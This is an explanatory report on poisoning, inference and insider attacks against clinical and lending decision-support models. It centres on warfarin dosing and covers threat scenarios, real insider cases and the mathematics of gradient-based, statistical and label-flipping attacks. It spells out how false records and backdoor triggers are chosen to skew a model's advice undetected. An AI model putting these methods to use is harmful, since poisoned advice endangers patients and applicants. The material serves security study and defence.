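# Poisoning, inference and insider attacks on decision-support models

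## What is a decision-support system, and where can its data be attacked?

A decision-support model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose output is advice for the person making a decision. Hospitals use such models to suggest drug doses and flag suspicious scans, and lenders use them to score applicants. Developers build these models from records of past cases. Someone who can alter those records may be able to change the advice. The advice may also allow anyone who sees it to work out facts about the people in the records. Both problems belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit models' dependence on data. Most of the evidence on decision support comes from medicine, with a little from lending.

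Three examples show the range of decision-support systems. A drug-dose calculator takes a patient's age, weight, other medicines and perhaps a genetic test, and returns a starting dose, which a physician prescribes or changes. A loan-risk score turns an applicant's income, debts and repayment history into a number, which a loan officer considers before approving or refusing the loan. A diagnostic image reader takes an X-ray or scan and returns a finding with a degree of confidence, and a radiologist signs the report. The dose calculator performs regression, predicting a quantity on a continuous scale. The image reader performs classification, choosing from a fixed list of labels. A loan score can be used for regression or classification, since a lender can turn the number into a yes or no by setting a cut-off.

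The person who reviews the system's advice is a real but limited safeguard. A pharmacist will stop a tenfold overdose, and a radiologist who looks at the same scan as the model may disagree with it. People catch advice that is plainly absurd or that conflicts with something they can see for themselves. But a physician who consults a dose calculator because nobody yet knows the patient's correct dose will probably not notice that its answer is 25 percent too high. A small bias spread over many patients is even harder to notice, because each clinician sees only a few of them.

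How soon a mistake comes to light also matters. A blood test can show within a week that a dose of blood thinner is wrong. A bad loan may take years to default, and a wrongly refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender may never discover that error. The human decision-maker offers no protection against leaks of information, because someone can use even sound advice to learn about the patients whose data it is based on.

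### Warfarin dosing

Much of the research on attacks against medical models uses one drug, the blood thinner warfarin. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. The range between the two is very small (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*). Physicians track the drug's effect with the international normalized ratio (INR), which *A Genome-Wide Association Study Confirms VKORC1, CYP2C9, and CYP4F2* defines as the time a patient's blood takes to coagulate relative to a reference sample. The usual target is between 2 and 3.

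The target is narrow, but the warfarin dose needed to reach it ranges from 1 to 20 mg a day, according to CPIC (2016), a consortium that writes guidelines for prescribing by genotype. Clinicians usually start near the population average of 4 to 5 mg, measure the INR at least weekly and adjust the dose. This can take weeks or months, during which the patient has a raised risk of bleeding or clotting. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2019) report in *Clinical Model for Predicting Warfarin Sensitivity* that complications from wrong warfarin doses are among the most common reasons for emergency visits, and they attribute about a third of the variation in dose to common genetic variants.

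A dosing model is meant to shorten the search by predicting the stable dose in advance. Its inputs are clinical facts (age, height, weight, race, other drugs) and, in fuller versions, the patient's variants of *CYP2C9*, the gene for the enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and *VKORC1*, the gene for the enzyme that warfarin targets. *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress* describes how researchers usually build such a model. They test each variable for an association with the maintenance dose, put the significant ones into a linear regression, and check the resulting equation on a smaller group of similar patients.

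No single hospital sees enough patients to estimate warfarin doses well for everyone, so 21 research groups in nine countries pooled their records as the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium. *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009) reports that the consortium fitted its equations to 4,043 patients and validated them on another 1,009. Security researchers took up the dataset partly because an expanded version, with 6,256 patients, can be downloaded.

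The consortium also counted a predicted dose as acceptable if it fell within 20 percent of the patient's true stable dose, a test that later work on attacks adopted. *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms* gives a mean stable dose of 32.33 mg a week in the consortium's data, with a standard deviation of 17.42 mg, so for an average patient anything from about 26 to 39 mg would pass. If every patient received 35 mg a week, the dose would fail the test for everyone in the low-dose group (21 mg or less) and the high-dose group (49 mg or more), as the Sanger Institute's *Could Genetics Improve Warfarin Dosing?* (2009) notes. The highest acceptable dose for anyone in the low-dose group is 25.2 mg, and the lowest for anyone in the high-dose group is 39.2 mg. Those two groups made up 46.2 percent of the patients.

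The genetic model was more accurate than a model that used clinical data alone, but it still made many errors. It correctly identified 49.4 percent of the validation patients who needed 21 mg or less, compared with 33.3 percent for the clinical model. Among patients who needed 49 mg or more, the figures were 24.8 and 7.2 percent. A physician who finds that the calculator was wrong about a high-dose patient therefore has little reason to suspect tampering, because the model often makes such errors without it.

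### One record's path

Suppose a 68-year-old woman treated at one of the contributing clinics does well on 24 mg of warfarin a week. Her record begins when a nurse enters her height, weight and medicines and a laboratory returns her genotype. Anyone with permission to write to the chart can alter these values, and anyone with permission to read it can copy them. Data can also come from devices. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) describes a future in which medical models learn from sensor readings sent in by many participants, so an attacker who controls a few devices could influence the treatment of many patients.

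Next the record needs a label, the answer that the model will learn to reproduce. For warfarin, the label is the stable dose, which is based on measurement. The Swedish study in *A Genome-Wide Association Study Confirms VKORC1, CYP2C9, and CYP4F2* used the mean weekly dose over at least three consecutive INR readings between 2 and 3. A loan's label is whether the borrower repaid. A scan's label is often one specialist's judgement, so someone employed to label scans can falsify it without altering the image. A false label is hard to spot because the rest of the record is still true.

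The clinic then removes the woman's name and sends her row to the consortium, whose coordinators merge it with thousands of others. They can hardly compare a value with a paper chart on another continent, but they can look for values that make no sense. For example, *Ensemble of machine learning algorithms using the stacked generalization approach* cleaned the expanded dataset by estimating missing heights and weights from the other variables, excluding 17 patients with rare gene variants, and dropping one patient whose recorded dose was 315 mg a week, which left 5,743 people. The 315 mg row stood out because it was almost ten times the mean. If someone changed the woman's dose from 24 mg to 40 mg, the false value would be less than half a standard deviation above the mean, and no range check would remove it. Pooling also creates more copies of the data, any of which someone can steal through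 ordinary data theft, without access to a model.

In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels. For linear regression the model is

f(x) = w·x + b

where x holds the patient's characteristics, w holds a weight for each of them and b is a constant. The algorithm chooses w and b to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the recorded dose, usually with a penalty on large weights. The squaring gives badly fitting records a great deal of pull: a row that the model misses by 20 mg contributes a hundred times as much to the total as a row that it misses by 2 mg. An attacker with a few rows to spend can exploit that. Someone who controls the training code or the machine it runs on has no need of such indirect means and can change the weights outright. Once training ends, the woman's row is no longer present as a row, but it has left some influence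 on w and b, and attacks that infer facts about training data work from influence of this kind.

Before release, the developers validate the model on records that they kept out of training. Validation is good at exposing a model that has become worse for all patients, but much weaker at exposing damage confined to a small group. If 20 of the consortium's 1,009 validation patients shared an uncommon characteristic and the model failed all 20, the share of acceptable doses would fall by at most two percentage points. If the validation and training records come from the same pool, an attacker who contributed to that pool may have corrupted the validation records as well.

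At deployment, a physician enters a new patient's details and reads the recommendation. An attacker can falsify those details, which changes that patient's recommendation but not the model. The deployed model can also leak information about its training data, because anyone with an account can submit real or invented patients and study the recommendations. If the model is a dosing equation published in a journal, anyone can do this without an account.

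Data from a decision-support system's use often goes back into its training. *Securing AI Systems*, which Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) wrote for Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes a general architecture in which data from daily operation is used for continuous or periodic retraining. A value that someone falsified to change one decision then becomes a training record and can influence later ones. Attackers have already exploited retraining in other kinds of systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists real attacks that relied on the system continuing to learn after its release. The targets were a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of which advised a clinician or a lender.

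### What the attacker wants

Researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The motive behind the goal can be personal, financial or political. Müller and colleagues imagine a malicious doctor, an underpaid caregiver, a company trying to ruin a competitor's reputation and a speculator betting that the competitor's shares will fall. The part of the goal that matters for analyzing an attack is which property of the system the attacker means to violate.

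Attacks on integrity make the model give wrong advice. In data poisoning, the attacker does this by altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Indiscriminate poisoning* degrades the predictions for everyone. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an attack on availability, because a model that is wrong about everyone is effectively unavailable. *Targeted poisoning* changes the output for chosen cases, such as one patient or all patients who share certain characteristics, and aims to leave other outputs unchanged. *Backdoor poisoning* plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern in an image, a phrase in a text or a characteristic of the patient. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs. In medicine, an attacker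 can sometimes do without control over the inputs, because a trigger such as a combination of age and diagnosis will occur naturally in some patients.

In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker alters an input when the model is used, for instance by changing pixels in a scan so slightly that the radiologist sees nothing odd but the model's finding flips. Evasion needs no access to the training data, but the attacker has to repeat it for every case they want to influence. One successful poisoning can affect every patient until somebody replaces the model.

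Attacks on confidentiality extract information from the system's advice without changing it. *Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in the training data, which is harmful in itself if the data came from a study of people with one rare disease. *Attribute inference* means working out a person's unknown attribute from the model's output and other known facts. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced it for warfarin models, where the attribute was a genetic marker, and called it model inversion. *Property inference* means working out a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a certain condition. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a model can leak information through its outputs even if cryptography kept every record hidden during training.

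### What the attacker knows and can do

An attacker with white-box access sees the model's parameters and outputs, while one with black-box access sees only the outputs. Papers on poisoning use the two terms more loosely, so it is hard to compare their results without checking what each attacker knew. The black-box attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' paper knows the learning algorithm and which variables it uses, but not the training data or the parameters. The one in Müller and colleagues' paper doesn't even know what kind of model it is attacking. Both have a substitute dataset from the same field, which is a mild assumption for warfarin because anyone can download the consortium's records.

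An attacker's capability is what they can access or change. Vassilev and colleagues list control over the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, as well as the ability to query the model. They also distinguish attackers who can supply records but cannot choose the labels, for example because a separate office does the labelling. A data-level attacker can add or change records but has no control over the training code or the deployed model. An insider has legitimate access to the data, the labels, the model or its training through a job or contract, but many insiders can do no more than a data-level attacker.

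Data-level attackers are limited mainly by how many records they can poison. If an attacker adds *p* poisoned records (the poison count) to *n* clean ones, the poisoning rate is *p*/(*n* + *p*), so 100 false records among 4,900 genuine ones make a rate of 2 percent. Jagielski and colleagues note that researchers have rarely considered rates above 20 percent, because few real attackers could control so much of the data. Müller and colleagues chose 2 percent for their warfarin experiment, which was enough to worsen the doses. They based the figure on the dataset's 59 contributors, who supplied an average of 1.7 percent each, or about 86 of the 5,052 patient records. The average doesn't show how much the largest contributor supplied, though, and an insider who could edit everything a research group sends would control more, since the average share among the consortium's 21 groups is nearly 5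 percent.

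## Who can reach the data, and has anyone misused that access?

How much of a training set one person can corrupt depends mostly on their role. A patient can falsify one record, a data analyst can rewrite all of them, and the company that sells the model can change the model directly. Several other roles fall in between. Most people who could poison a medical model have ordinary duties and no special technical rights.

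### What each kind of access allows

Patients and loan applicants have the least power. They can misstate which medicines they take or how much they earn, and sometimes distort what others measure. A warfarin patient who secretly skips tablets will have a low INR, so the physician raises the dose, and the record then shows a stable dose higher than the patient needs. Patients cannot normally see other people's records or the model's parameters, and genetic tests and payslips limit what patients and applicants can invent. But patients' false statements are easy to hide because many honest patients forget what they take. One patient can have little effect on a model unless many others give the same false information.

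A clerk, nurse or technician who enters records could falsify the data of 250 people in a year, at five a week for 50 working weeks. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort of routine access as the most practical route for an attacker, and lists radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators among those who have it. These employees see their own department's records, and perhaps the model's advice, but they seldom know how developers will select and use the data. A plausible false value looks like a typing error. The audit log, which ties each entry to an account and a time, can expose the person who entered it, as can a second copy of the value on the laboratory's own machine, but only if someone has a reason to check.

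A labeller can see only the cases sent for labelling and change only their labels, but false labels are easy to hide among honest disagreements. Abtahi and colleagues put disagreement among radiologists at about 3 to 5 percent of cases, even in expert panels. A labeller who honestly disagrees with colleagues on 3 percent of scans could therefore falsify the labels on another 2 percent, or 200 in every 10,000, and stay within that range. If all 200 came from one group of patients, checking that group's labels might still reveal the pattern.

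People who rate a language model's answers are in a similar position, because their ratings serve as labels when developers adjust the model. A hospital may collect only a few thousand ratings, so each one has more influence than a single scan in a large image collection.

A data analyst works between collection and training, and can see every record and alter them all with a short script. The analyst may also decide which patients to exclude, how to fill in missing values and which records to keep back for validation. These decisions can do damage even if the analyst enters no false values. The researchers who cleaned the expanded warfarin dataset had a legitimate reason to remove 17 patients with rare gene variants. An analyst who removed most patients over 80 as "incomplete" would change the doses that the model recommends for that age group, and a colleague might well mistake the removal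 for an honest judgement about data quality. If the original records survive in the hospital's own systems, an investigator could compare them with the analyst's version.

When several institutions build a model together, each controls everything it contributes. A dishonest institution can falsify records and labels together, avoiding the inconsistencies that might expose a single dishonest employee. The others may attribute unusual values to a different local population. In federated learning, where institutions share model updates but keep their records, it can also manipulate the updates, which goes beyond a data-level attack. It usually receives the shared model too, which gives it white-box access, but it cannot inspect the other institutions' records.

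A model engineer can change the training code, the finished weights, or the tests that would expose such changes. Colleagues can catch this by reviewing the code or repeating the training and comparing the results, but a small team may have nobody free to do either.

A vendor has the same control over its model as an in-house engineer would, but many hospitals or banks may use that model, and they usually see only its outputs. Abtahi and colleagues add that contracts can keep customers from examining a proprietary model closely. The vendor may know far less about a hospital's patients than the hospital's clerks do, so a clerk may be better placed to harm a particular patient despite having less control over the model. A hospital that builds its own model is still exposed, because its clerks, labellers and analysts have the same access as before and its engineers will probably start from a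 model or software that somebody else made.

### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

Some insiders damage data without meaning to. The Center for Internet Security's *Insider Threats* describes careless health care employees who click on a malicious link or lose a device full of patient data, and malicious ones who sell records or give away access codes. A compromised insider is an honest employee whose account an outsider has taken over.

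A training algorithm treats a false dose the same way whether it came from malice, fatigue or a stolen password. But careless mistakes are often scattered, some too high and some too low, so their effects on a dosing model partly cancel out, whereas an attacker pushes the values in one direction. Some careless mistakes do that too. If a clinic enters daily doses in a column meant for weekly doses, every value is seven times too small, which could do more damage than a cautious attacker would attempt.

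The kind of insider also affects what an investigator can learn from the audit log. If an employee acted maliciously, the log may identify the culprit. If the employee was careless, it may lead to an honest explanation and a correction. If the account was compromised, the change is logged under the name of the account's owner, who will truthfully deny having made it.

### Eight hypothetical attacks on hospitals

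Abtahi and colleagues offer the most detailed account of what an insider might do to medical AI. They reviewed research on AI security and medical AI from 2019 to 2025, concentrating on major conferences and journals, and chose 41 studies for their rigour and relevance to health care. They gave priority to studies that reported reproducible poisoning attacks with measured results, examined realistic attackers and targeted kinds of model that hospitals use. Choosing studies this way is reasonable for learning how attacks work, but it is a poor guide to how often they fail, because studies in which poisoning didn't work were less likely to qualify.

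From this literature they construct an insider who can attack only through the data. The attacker can insert poisoned samples during routine data collection, knows roughly what type of model the hospital uses, and can contribute to the training data through a legitimate job. The attacker cannot access the model's code, the training infrastructure or privileged system controls, cannot modify the deployed system, and cannot manipulate data outside the scope of the job. Possible motives include harming certain patients, sabotaging the hospital, helping a competitor and personal gain.

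The researchers then imagined eight attacks, which the following table summarises. The confidence ratings are their own. "Medium" means that similar studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means that the researchers extrapolated with considerable uncertainty.

| Imagined result | Attacker | What the attacker alters | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
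| Pneumonia detector misses cases in chosen demographic groups | Insider with access to the image archive | 250–300 images in a million | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model favours certain medicines | Insider with access to feedback | 100–200 examples among 1,000–5,000 | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | Insider with system access | Feedback that the scheduler learns from | 3–6 months | Medium |
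| Shared pathology model misclassifies rare cancers | One compromised institution among 20–50 | Updates to the shared model | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Diagnostic models absorb false patterns from staged patient visits | 200–500 recruits posing as patients | Under 0.1 percent of health records | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation favours certain centres or groups | Insider at the allocation network | 500–1,000 of over 100,000 past records | 3–5 years | Low |
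| Crisis triage gives certain groups lower priority | Insider with access to past crisis records | 300–500 records | Over 1 year | Low |
| A purchased medical model carries a backdoor into 50–200 institutions | State, competitor or vendor insider | 1,000–2,000 training samples | Over 1 year | Medium |

All eight scenarios are hypothetical, as Abtahi and colleagues state, and they did not attack any working hospital system. They estimated the detection times by expert judgement, guided by the published experiments. No hospital has ever timed how long it takes to discover one of these attacks. The estimate of three to five years for organ allocation, for example, reflects the small number of transplants (about 40,000 a year in the United States) and the years it takes for differences in survival to become clear.

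None of the eight scenarios receives the researchers' "high" rating, which requires direct support from studies relevant to health care. This matters because their broader warning, that a few hundred poisoned samples are enough whatever the size of the dataset, relies largely on laboratory benchmarks from outside medicine.

Some scenarios also give the attacker more power than the three limits allow. The compromised institution alters model updates, which the researchers permit as a special assumption for federated learning, and the attacker in the vendor scenario compromises the training process. These attacks may be realistic, but a radiology technician could not carry them out. The pneumonia and organ-allocation scenarios fit the original description much better because the attacker changes only records.

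The staged visits look the least likely. Over 12 to 18 months, the recruits would visit clinics with scripted histories, and AI note-taking software would transcribe what they said into genuine medical records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate this would cost $20,000 to $200,000, at $100 to $400 for each recruit, which a company or government could easily afford. But the organiser would need every one of hundreds of strangers to keep quiet, and would need the health system to train a model on the right records afterwards.

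The study is most persuasive on how many people have access. It argues that quality checks look for mislabelling and technical failures, so believable values entered by an insider may pass them all. It also argues that privacy law makes coordinated attacks harder to investigate. It proposes comparing the outputs of several different models to detect poisoning, but nobody has yet validated this method in clinical use.

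### Starting from the system or from known intruders

In an earlier analysis, *Safeguarding Healthcare*, Hamel, Zarcu and colleagues (2023) used diagrams of how data and messages move through a clinical decision-support system to find where security or privacy could be breached. They then classified the threats with Security Cards, a deck of prompts about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and with STRIDE, a standard checklist for software security. Finally, they described "personae non gratae", profiles of people who pose a significant threat to the system.

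The letters of STRIDE stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In the warfarin clinic, a technician who logs in as a colleague is spoofing, and one who changes a recorded dose from 24 mg to 40 mg is tampering. If several people share a login, the technician can later deny making the change, which is repudiation. Membership inference is a form of information disclosure. Someone who makes the dose calculator unavailable causes a denial of service, and a clerk who obtains an administrator's rights has elevated their privilege.

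In this scheme, poisoning is one of several kinds of tampering. This gives the checklist a practical advantage over a list of poisoning attacks, because it prompts a hospital to ask about shared logins. These have nothing to do with machine learning but may determine whether the hospital can ever identify an insider. The checklist's weakness is that it treats a poisoned record much like any other altered record. To learn how the record affects a model's advice, a hospital would still need experimental evidence like that of Abtahi and colleagues.

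Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, started with intruders known to target health care. They took 25 hacking groups, 14 families of malware and 5 campaigns from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intrusion techniques run by MITRE, a US research organisation. They listed every technique in each of the 44 entries, which produced 1,214 records covering 333 techniques from 2017 to 2024. They then matched the techniques to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

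Each of the 1,214 records shows that a group, malware family or campaign has used a certain technique somewhere. The records do not represent individual incidents or attacks on medical AI. An entity qualified if at least one reliable source showed it targeting health care, so it may have used some of its techniques only against other industries. MITRE publishes just 33 of the links between the two catalogues. Rahi and colleagues inferred the other 300 by comparing the general purposes of the techniques, and they acknowledge that these links are weaker. The reporting is also somewhat careless, since the share of techniques for evading detection is 15 to 20 percent in the results but more than a quarter in the discussion.

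The most useful result on compromised insiders is that 12 of the 44 entities use valid accounts. Rahi and colleagues point out that the resulting log entries look like the legitimate user's own activity. They also calculate that five campaigns lasted a mean of 517 days, with a range of 61 to 731. An intruder who kept a technician's account for 517 days could falsify records throughout that time, quite possibly until the developers next retrained the model. Rahi and colleagues conclude that hospitals already face the people who could attack their AI. This is plausible as a claim about access, but it is much less certain that those people would bother to change training data when they can already steal it or demand a ransom for it.

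### What has actually happened

The case closest to the organ-allocation scenario comes from Houston. On January 14, 2026, a grand jury indicted John Stevenson Bynon Jr., who had directed liver transplant surgery at Memorial Hermann's Texas Medical Center, on five counts of making false statements in health care matters. According to *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, the false entries made patients ineligible for donor livers while they still appeared on the waiting list, and the patients, their families and other members of their medical teams did not know.

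The doctor allegedly blocked transplants by manipulating the donor criteria in patients' records. Each record states which donors the patient can accept, and the patient receives offers only from donors who match. Law & Crime's *Doctor blocked patients from organ transplants by 'manipulating' donor criteria* cites a 2024 *New York Times* report that some patients at the hospital were listed as accepting only donors of impossible ages and weights, in one case a toddler weighing 300 pounds. A patient with such criteria would remain on the list but never receive an offer.

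The indictment covers five patients between March 2023 and March 2024, as CBS News reports in *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants*. Three of them died, and the other two received transplants at different hospitals. One patient was ineligible for about 149 days and another for about 69. Prosecutors have not suggested a motive. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Former Memorial Hermann transplant leader charged with falsifying records*, cites federal inspection documents in which the surgeon admitted altering records as "shortcuts" to ensure that patients were "safely transplanted". The charges remain allegations, and his lawyer says everything he did was lawful and in good faith. He was due back in federal court in August 2026, according to Parker, Saavedra and Martinez (2026), in *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying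 patient records*.

If the charges are true, someone altered the inputs to an allocation system, not its training data or a trained model. The charges show how little an insider might need to affect a decision, because one field in a record could take a patient out of consideration for months. They also show how long crude falsification might last. A simple check could have flagged a toddler recorded as weighing 300 pounds, yet the alleged changes continued for a year before the hospital found what it called irregularities in its donor acceptance criteria and paused the programme. But the charges involve only five patients' records, a hundredth of the smallest number that Abtahi and colleagues suppose an attacker would need to bias an organ allocation model.

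A second Houston case involves more routine access. In *Former VA Houston nurse indicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced charges against a former nurse at a veterans' hospital. Prosecutors allege that during a shift in July 2024 she entered several observations of a patient that she had not made, and the patient later died. Here too the alleged falsehoods were in a patient's record, and the case involves no model. But a model later trained on such records to predict which patients will deteriorate would learn from observations that never took place, even though the person who entered them had no interest in the model.

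The Center for Internet Security describes an older case from Texas, in which a hospital's night security guard installed malware on dozens of computers to attack rival hackers. Some of the computers were at nursing stations and held patient records. His job gave him access to the building but not to the data, so he was not strictly an insider. Investigators identified him from a video of himself that he had posted on YouTube. He pleaded guilty and received a nine-year sentence. The Center mentions no change to the patient records or to any model.

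The best-known accusation that an insider sabotaged AI training comes from outside medicine and lending. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) says the lawsuit alleges a deliberate attack on the infrastructure for training a large language model. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. The company says he disrupted a research project but no official projects or other business operations. Fortune (2024) relayed more dramatic claims from social media that the damage was as high as $10 million and that the intern attended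 meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless".

According to ByteDance, the intern targeted the training process and did not need to poison any data. The case is mainly useful as an example of motive and access. The alleged attacker was a junior employee with a grievance about computing resources, and the data-level attacker that Abtahi and colleagues describe could not do what he allegedly did.

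In a more recent espionage case, the US Justice Department announced on October 13, 2026 the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that, according to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' travel. Former employees told the newspaper that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and other attackers. The charges concern confidential information, and the article describes no change to inputs, training data or training.

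Outsiders have also tried to influence what language models learn. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes an effort by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, to make AI models repeat its propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that popular chatbots cite websites linked to the network. This is the only case here in which someone apparently tried to corrupt training data, and it used public web pages rather than clinical records. The citations don't prove that the attempt worked, because a chatbot can cite a page it found in a live search without having trained on it.

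### Are attacks rare, or do they go unnoticed?

None of these cases is a confirmed poisoning of a clinical model in use, and neither Abtahi and colleagues nor Rahi and colleagues reports one. None of the real attacks in the US standards institute's taxonomy had a clinical target. By contrast, the US health department recorded 1,710 security incidents in health care in the year to October 2024, according to Rahi and colleagues. Either poisoning of clinical models is rare, or hospitals do not notice it.

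Such poisoning is probably rare, because it is a roundabout way to achieve most things an insider might want. Someone who wants to harm or favour a particular patient can change that patient's record directly, as prosecutors say the Houston surgeon did. To get the same result by poisoning, the insider would have to falsify other people's records, wait for the developers to train on them, hope the change survived, and then rely on a physician to follow the advice. Thieves and extortionists can make money from the records directly. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect many future patients without touching their records, such as a company that wants physicians to prescribe more of its drug, but fewer people have such a motive.

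But there are equally good reasons to think hospitals would miss it. As with the warfarin calculator, slightly worse advice would be hard to tell from a model's ordinary errors. A hospital that noticed worse results in one group might blame biased data or a change in its patients. To investigate further, it would need to have kept the original training data and a correct version to compare it with.

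The known cases cannot settle the question, because they came to light for reasons that a careful poisoner would avoid. Nobody discovered any of them by examining a model's advice. The guard published a video of himself, the Houston records reportedly contained impossible donors, and the ByteDance intern allegedly disrupted his colleagues' project.

The absence of confirmed cases proves little. Suppose each poisoning attack independently has a 5 percent chance of becoming a publicly confirmed case. The probability that twenty attacks would produce no confirmed cases is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If the chance were 50 percent, the probability of no confirmed cases would be only about 3 percent after just five attacks. Nobody knows the true figure, but for subtle changes to a training set it is probably closer to 5 percent than to 50. The record so far is therefore good evidence against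 frequent, clumsy attacks on clinical models, but very weak evidence against a few careful ones.

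## How does corrupted training data change a dose or a risk estimate?

A false record does harm by changing the rule that a model fits to all its records. Suppose five patients differ in a single characteristic, x, and their stable weekly doses are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 mg for x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Linear regression fits these records exactly with the line 20 + 10x. If someone adds a sixth record with x = 4 and a dose of 0 mg, the best-fitting line becomes 27.5 + 2.5x. The model then recommends 37.5 mg for a new patient with x = 4, who needs 60 mg.

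The line moves because the original one misses the false record by 60 mg, which adds 3,600 to the total of squared errors. The new line misses that record by 37.5 mg and four of the genuine records by 7.5 to 22.5 mg, for a total of 2,250. With the new line, a patient with x = 1 still gets the right dose, but one with x = 0 gets 7.5 mg too much and one with x = 4 gets 22.5 mg too little.

The false record's position matters as well as its dose. If the attacker had entered (2, 0), in the middle of the range, the slope would have stayed at 10 and every recommendation would have fallen by about 6.7 mg. A record at the end of the range has what statisticians call high leverage, so it tilts the line. An attacker worried that a dose of zero would look absurd could enter (4, 20) instead, since another patient really does take 20 mg. This record would still cut the recommendation at x = 4 from 60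 to 45 mg.

One false record in six is a poisoning rate of 17 percent. A single false record among thousands of genuine ones would hardly move the line, so an attacker needs more of them and has to choose them carefully.

### The attacker's problem has two levels

Jagielski and colleagues express that choice as one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise W(D′, θ\*) over the poisoned records D_p,

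where θ\* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ).

In the second line, the defender fits the model's parameters θ (the weights w and the constant b) by minimising the loss L on the clean training data D_tr and the poisoned records D_p together, without knowing which are which. In the first line, the attacker tries to maximise the resulting model's error W on clean records D′.

If the attacker in the worked example can add one record with x between 0 and 4 and a dose between 0 and 60, the most damaging choice is (4, 0), which would raise the mean squared error on the five genuine patients from zero to 168.75. The record (2, 0) would raise it to only 44.4.

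The problem is hard because the defender's solution changes whenever the attacker adjusts a record. The same formula covers targeted poisoning if W counts only the patients the attacker wants to harm. Jagielski and colleagues tested only indiscriminate poisoning, so their results show how badly a model can fail overall, not how precisely an attacker could target the errors.

### Three ways to make the false records

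In the gradient-based attack, the attacker copies some genuine records at random, reverses their doses, and then improves each false record by small steps. For every step the attacker must know how a slight change to the record x_c would change the error on clean data. The chain rule divides this into two parts:

∇W = (∇θ)ᵀ · ∇_θ W

where the first two gradients are taken with respect to x_c. The last factor, the effect of the parameters on the error, is simple to compute. The factor ∇θ, the effect of the record on the parameters, is harder, because it depends on how the defender will refit the model. But at the best fit the gradient of the defender's loss is zero, and it must still be zero after the record has moved. That condition gives a set of linear equations, which the attacker solves for ∇θ. The attacker then moves the record in the direction that increases the error, refits the model,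 and repeats until the error stops growing.

Earlier attacks of this kind changed only the characteristics in a false record, because they targeted classifiers, whose labels come from a short list. A dose can take any value, so Jagielski and colleagues also adjusted the dose, which usually did more damage.

The full version of the attack requires the training data, the list of variables, the learning algorithm and the fitted parameters, none of which a clerk would have. When Jagielski and colleagues built the false records from a substitute dataset instead, the attack usually worked about as well. On the loan data, it produced errors 3 to 10 percent higher than the attack that used the real training data. But for ridge regression on house prices, it produced less than half the error.

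The statistical attack needs only some summary statistics and the ability to query the model. It works because the most damaging records tend to lie at the corners of the permitted range, as (4, 0) does. The attacker invents patients whose characteristics have roughly the same means and correlations as those of real patients, then pushes each characteristic to an extreme. The attacker queries the model for each invented patient's dose and records the opposite extreme as the dose given. On the loan data, this takes about a hundredth of a second, compared with 160 seconds for the gradient-based attack.

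Müller and colleagues object that someone contributing records to a future model may have no model to query. Their label-flipping attack, Flip, needs only a substitute dataset of real records and an idea of which doses are plausible. The attacker selects the records whose doses are nearest to either end of the plausible range and changes each dose to the opposite end, leaving the patient's characteristics unchanged. Since warfarin doses cluster towards the low end, most of the false records would probably show low-dose patients as needing the highest dose in the range.

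Flip also works on models that the statistical attack barely affects. When Müller and colleagues used the statistical attack at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, a neural network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. The statistical attack invents patients with extreme values for every characteristic. Few real patients are like this, so a flexible model can fit the invented ones without changing its other predictions. Flip's false records have the characteristics of real patients, so the model cannot fit both the false records and the real ones.

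Records made by Jagielski and colleagues' statistical attack start with the same averages as the real data, but the attacker then pushes them to the extremes. Müller and colleagues describe the resulting records as forming a few isolated clusters. This undermines Jagielski and colleagues' claim that their false records resemble genuine ones and are therefore hard to filter out.

### Doses, interest rates and house prices

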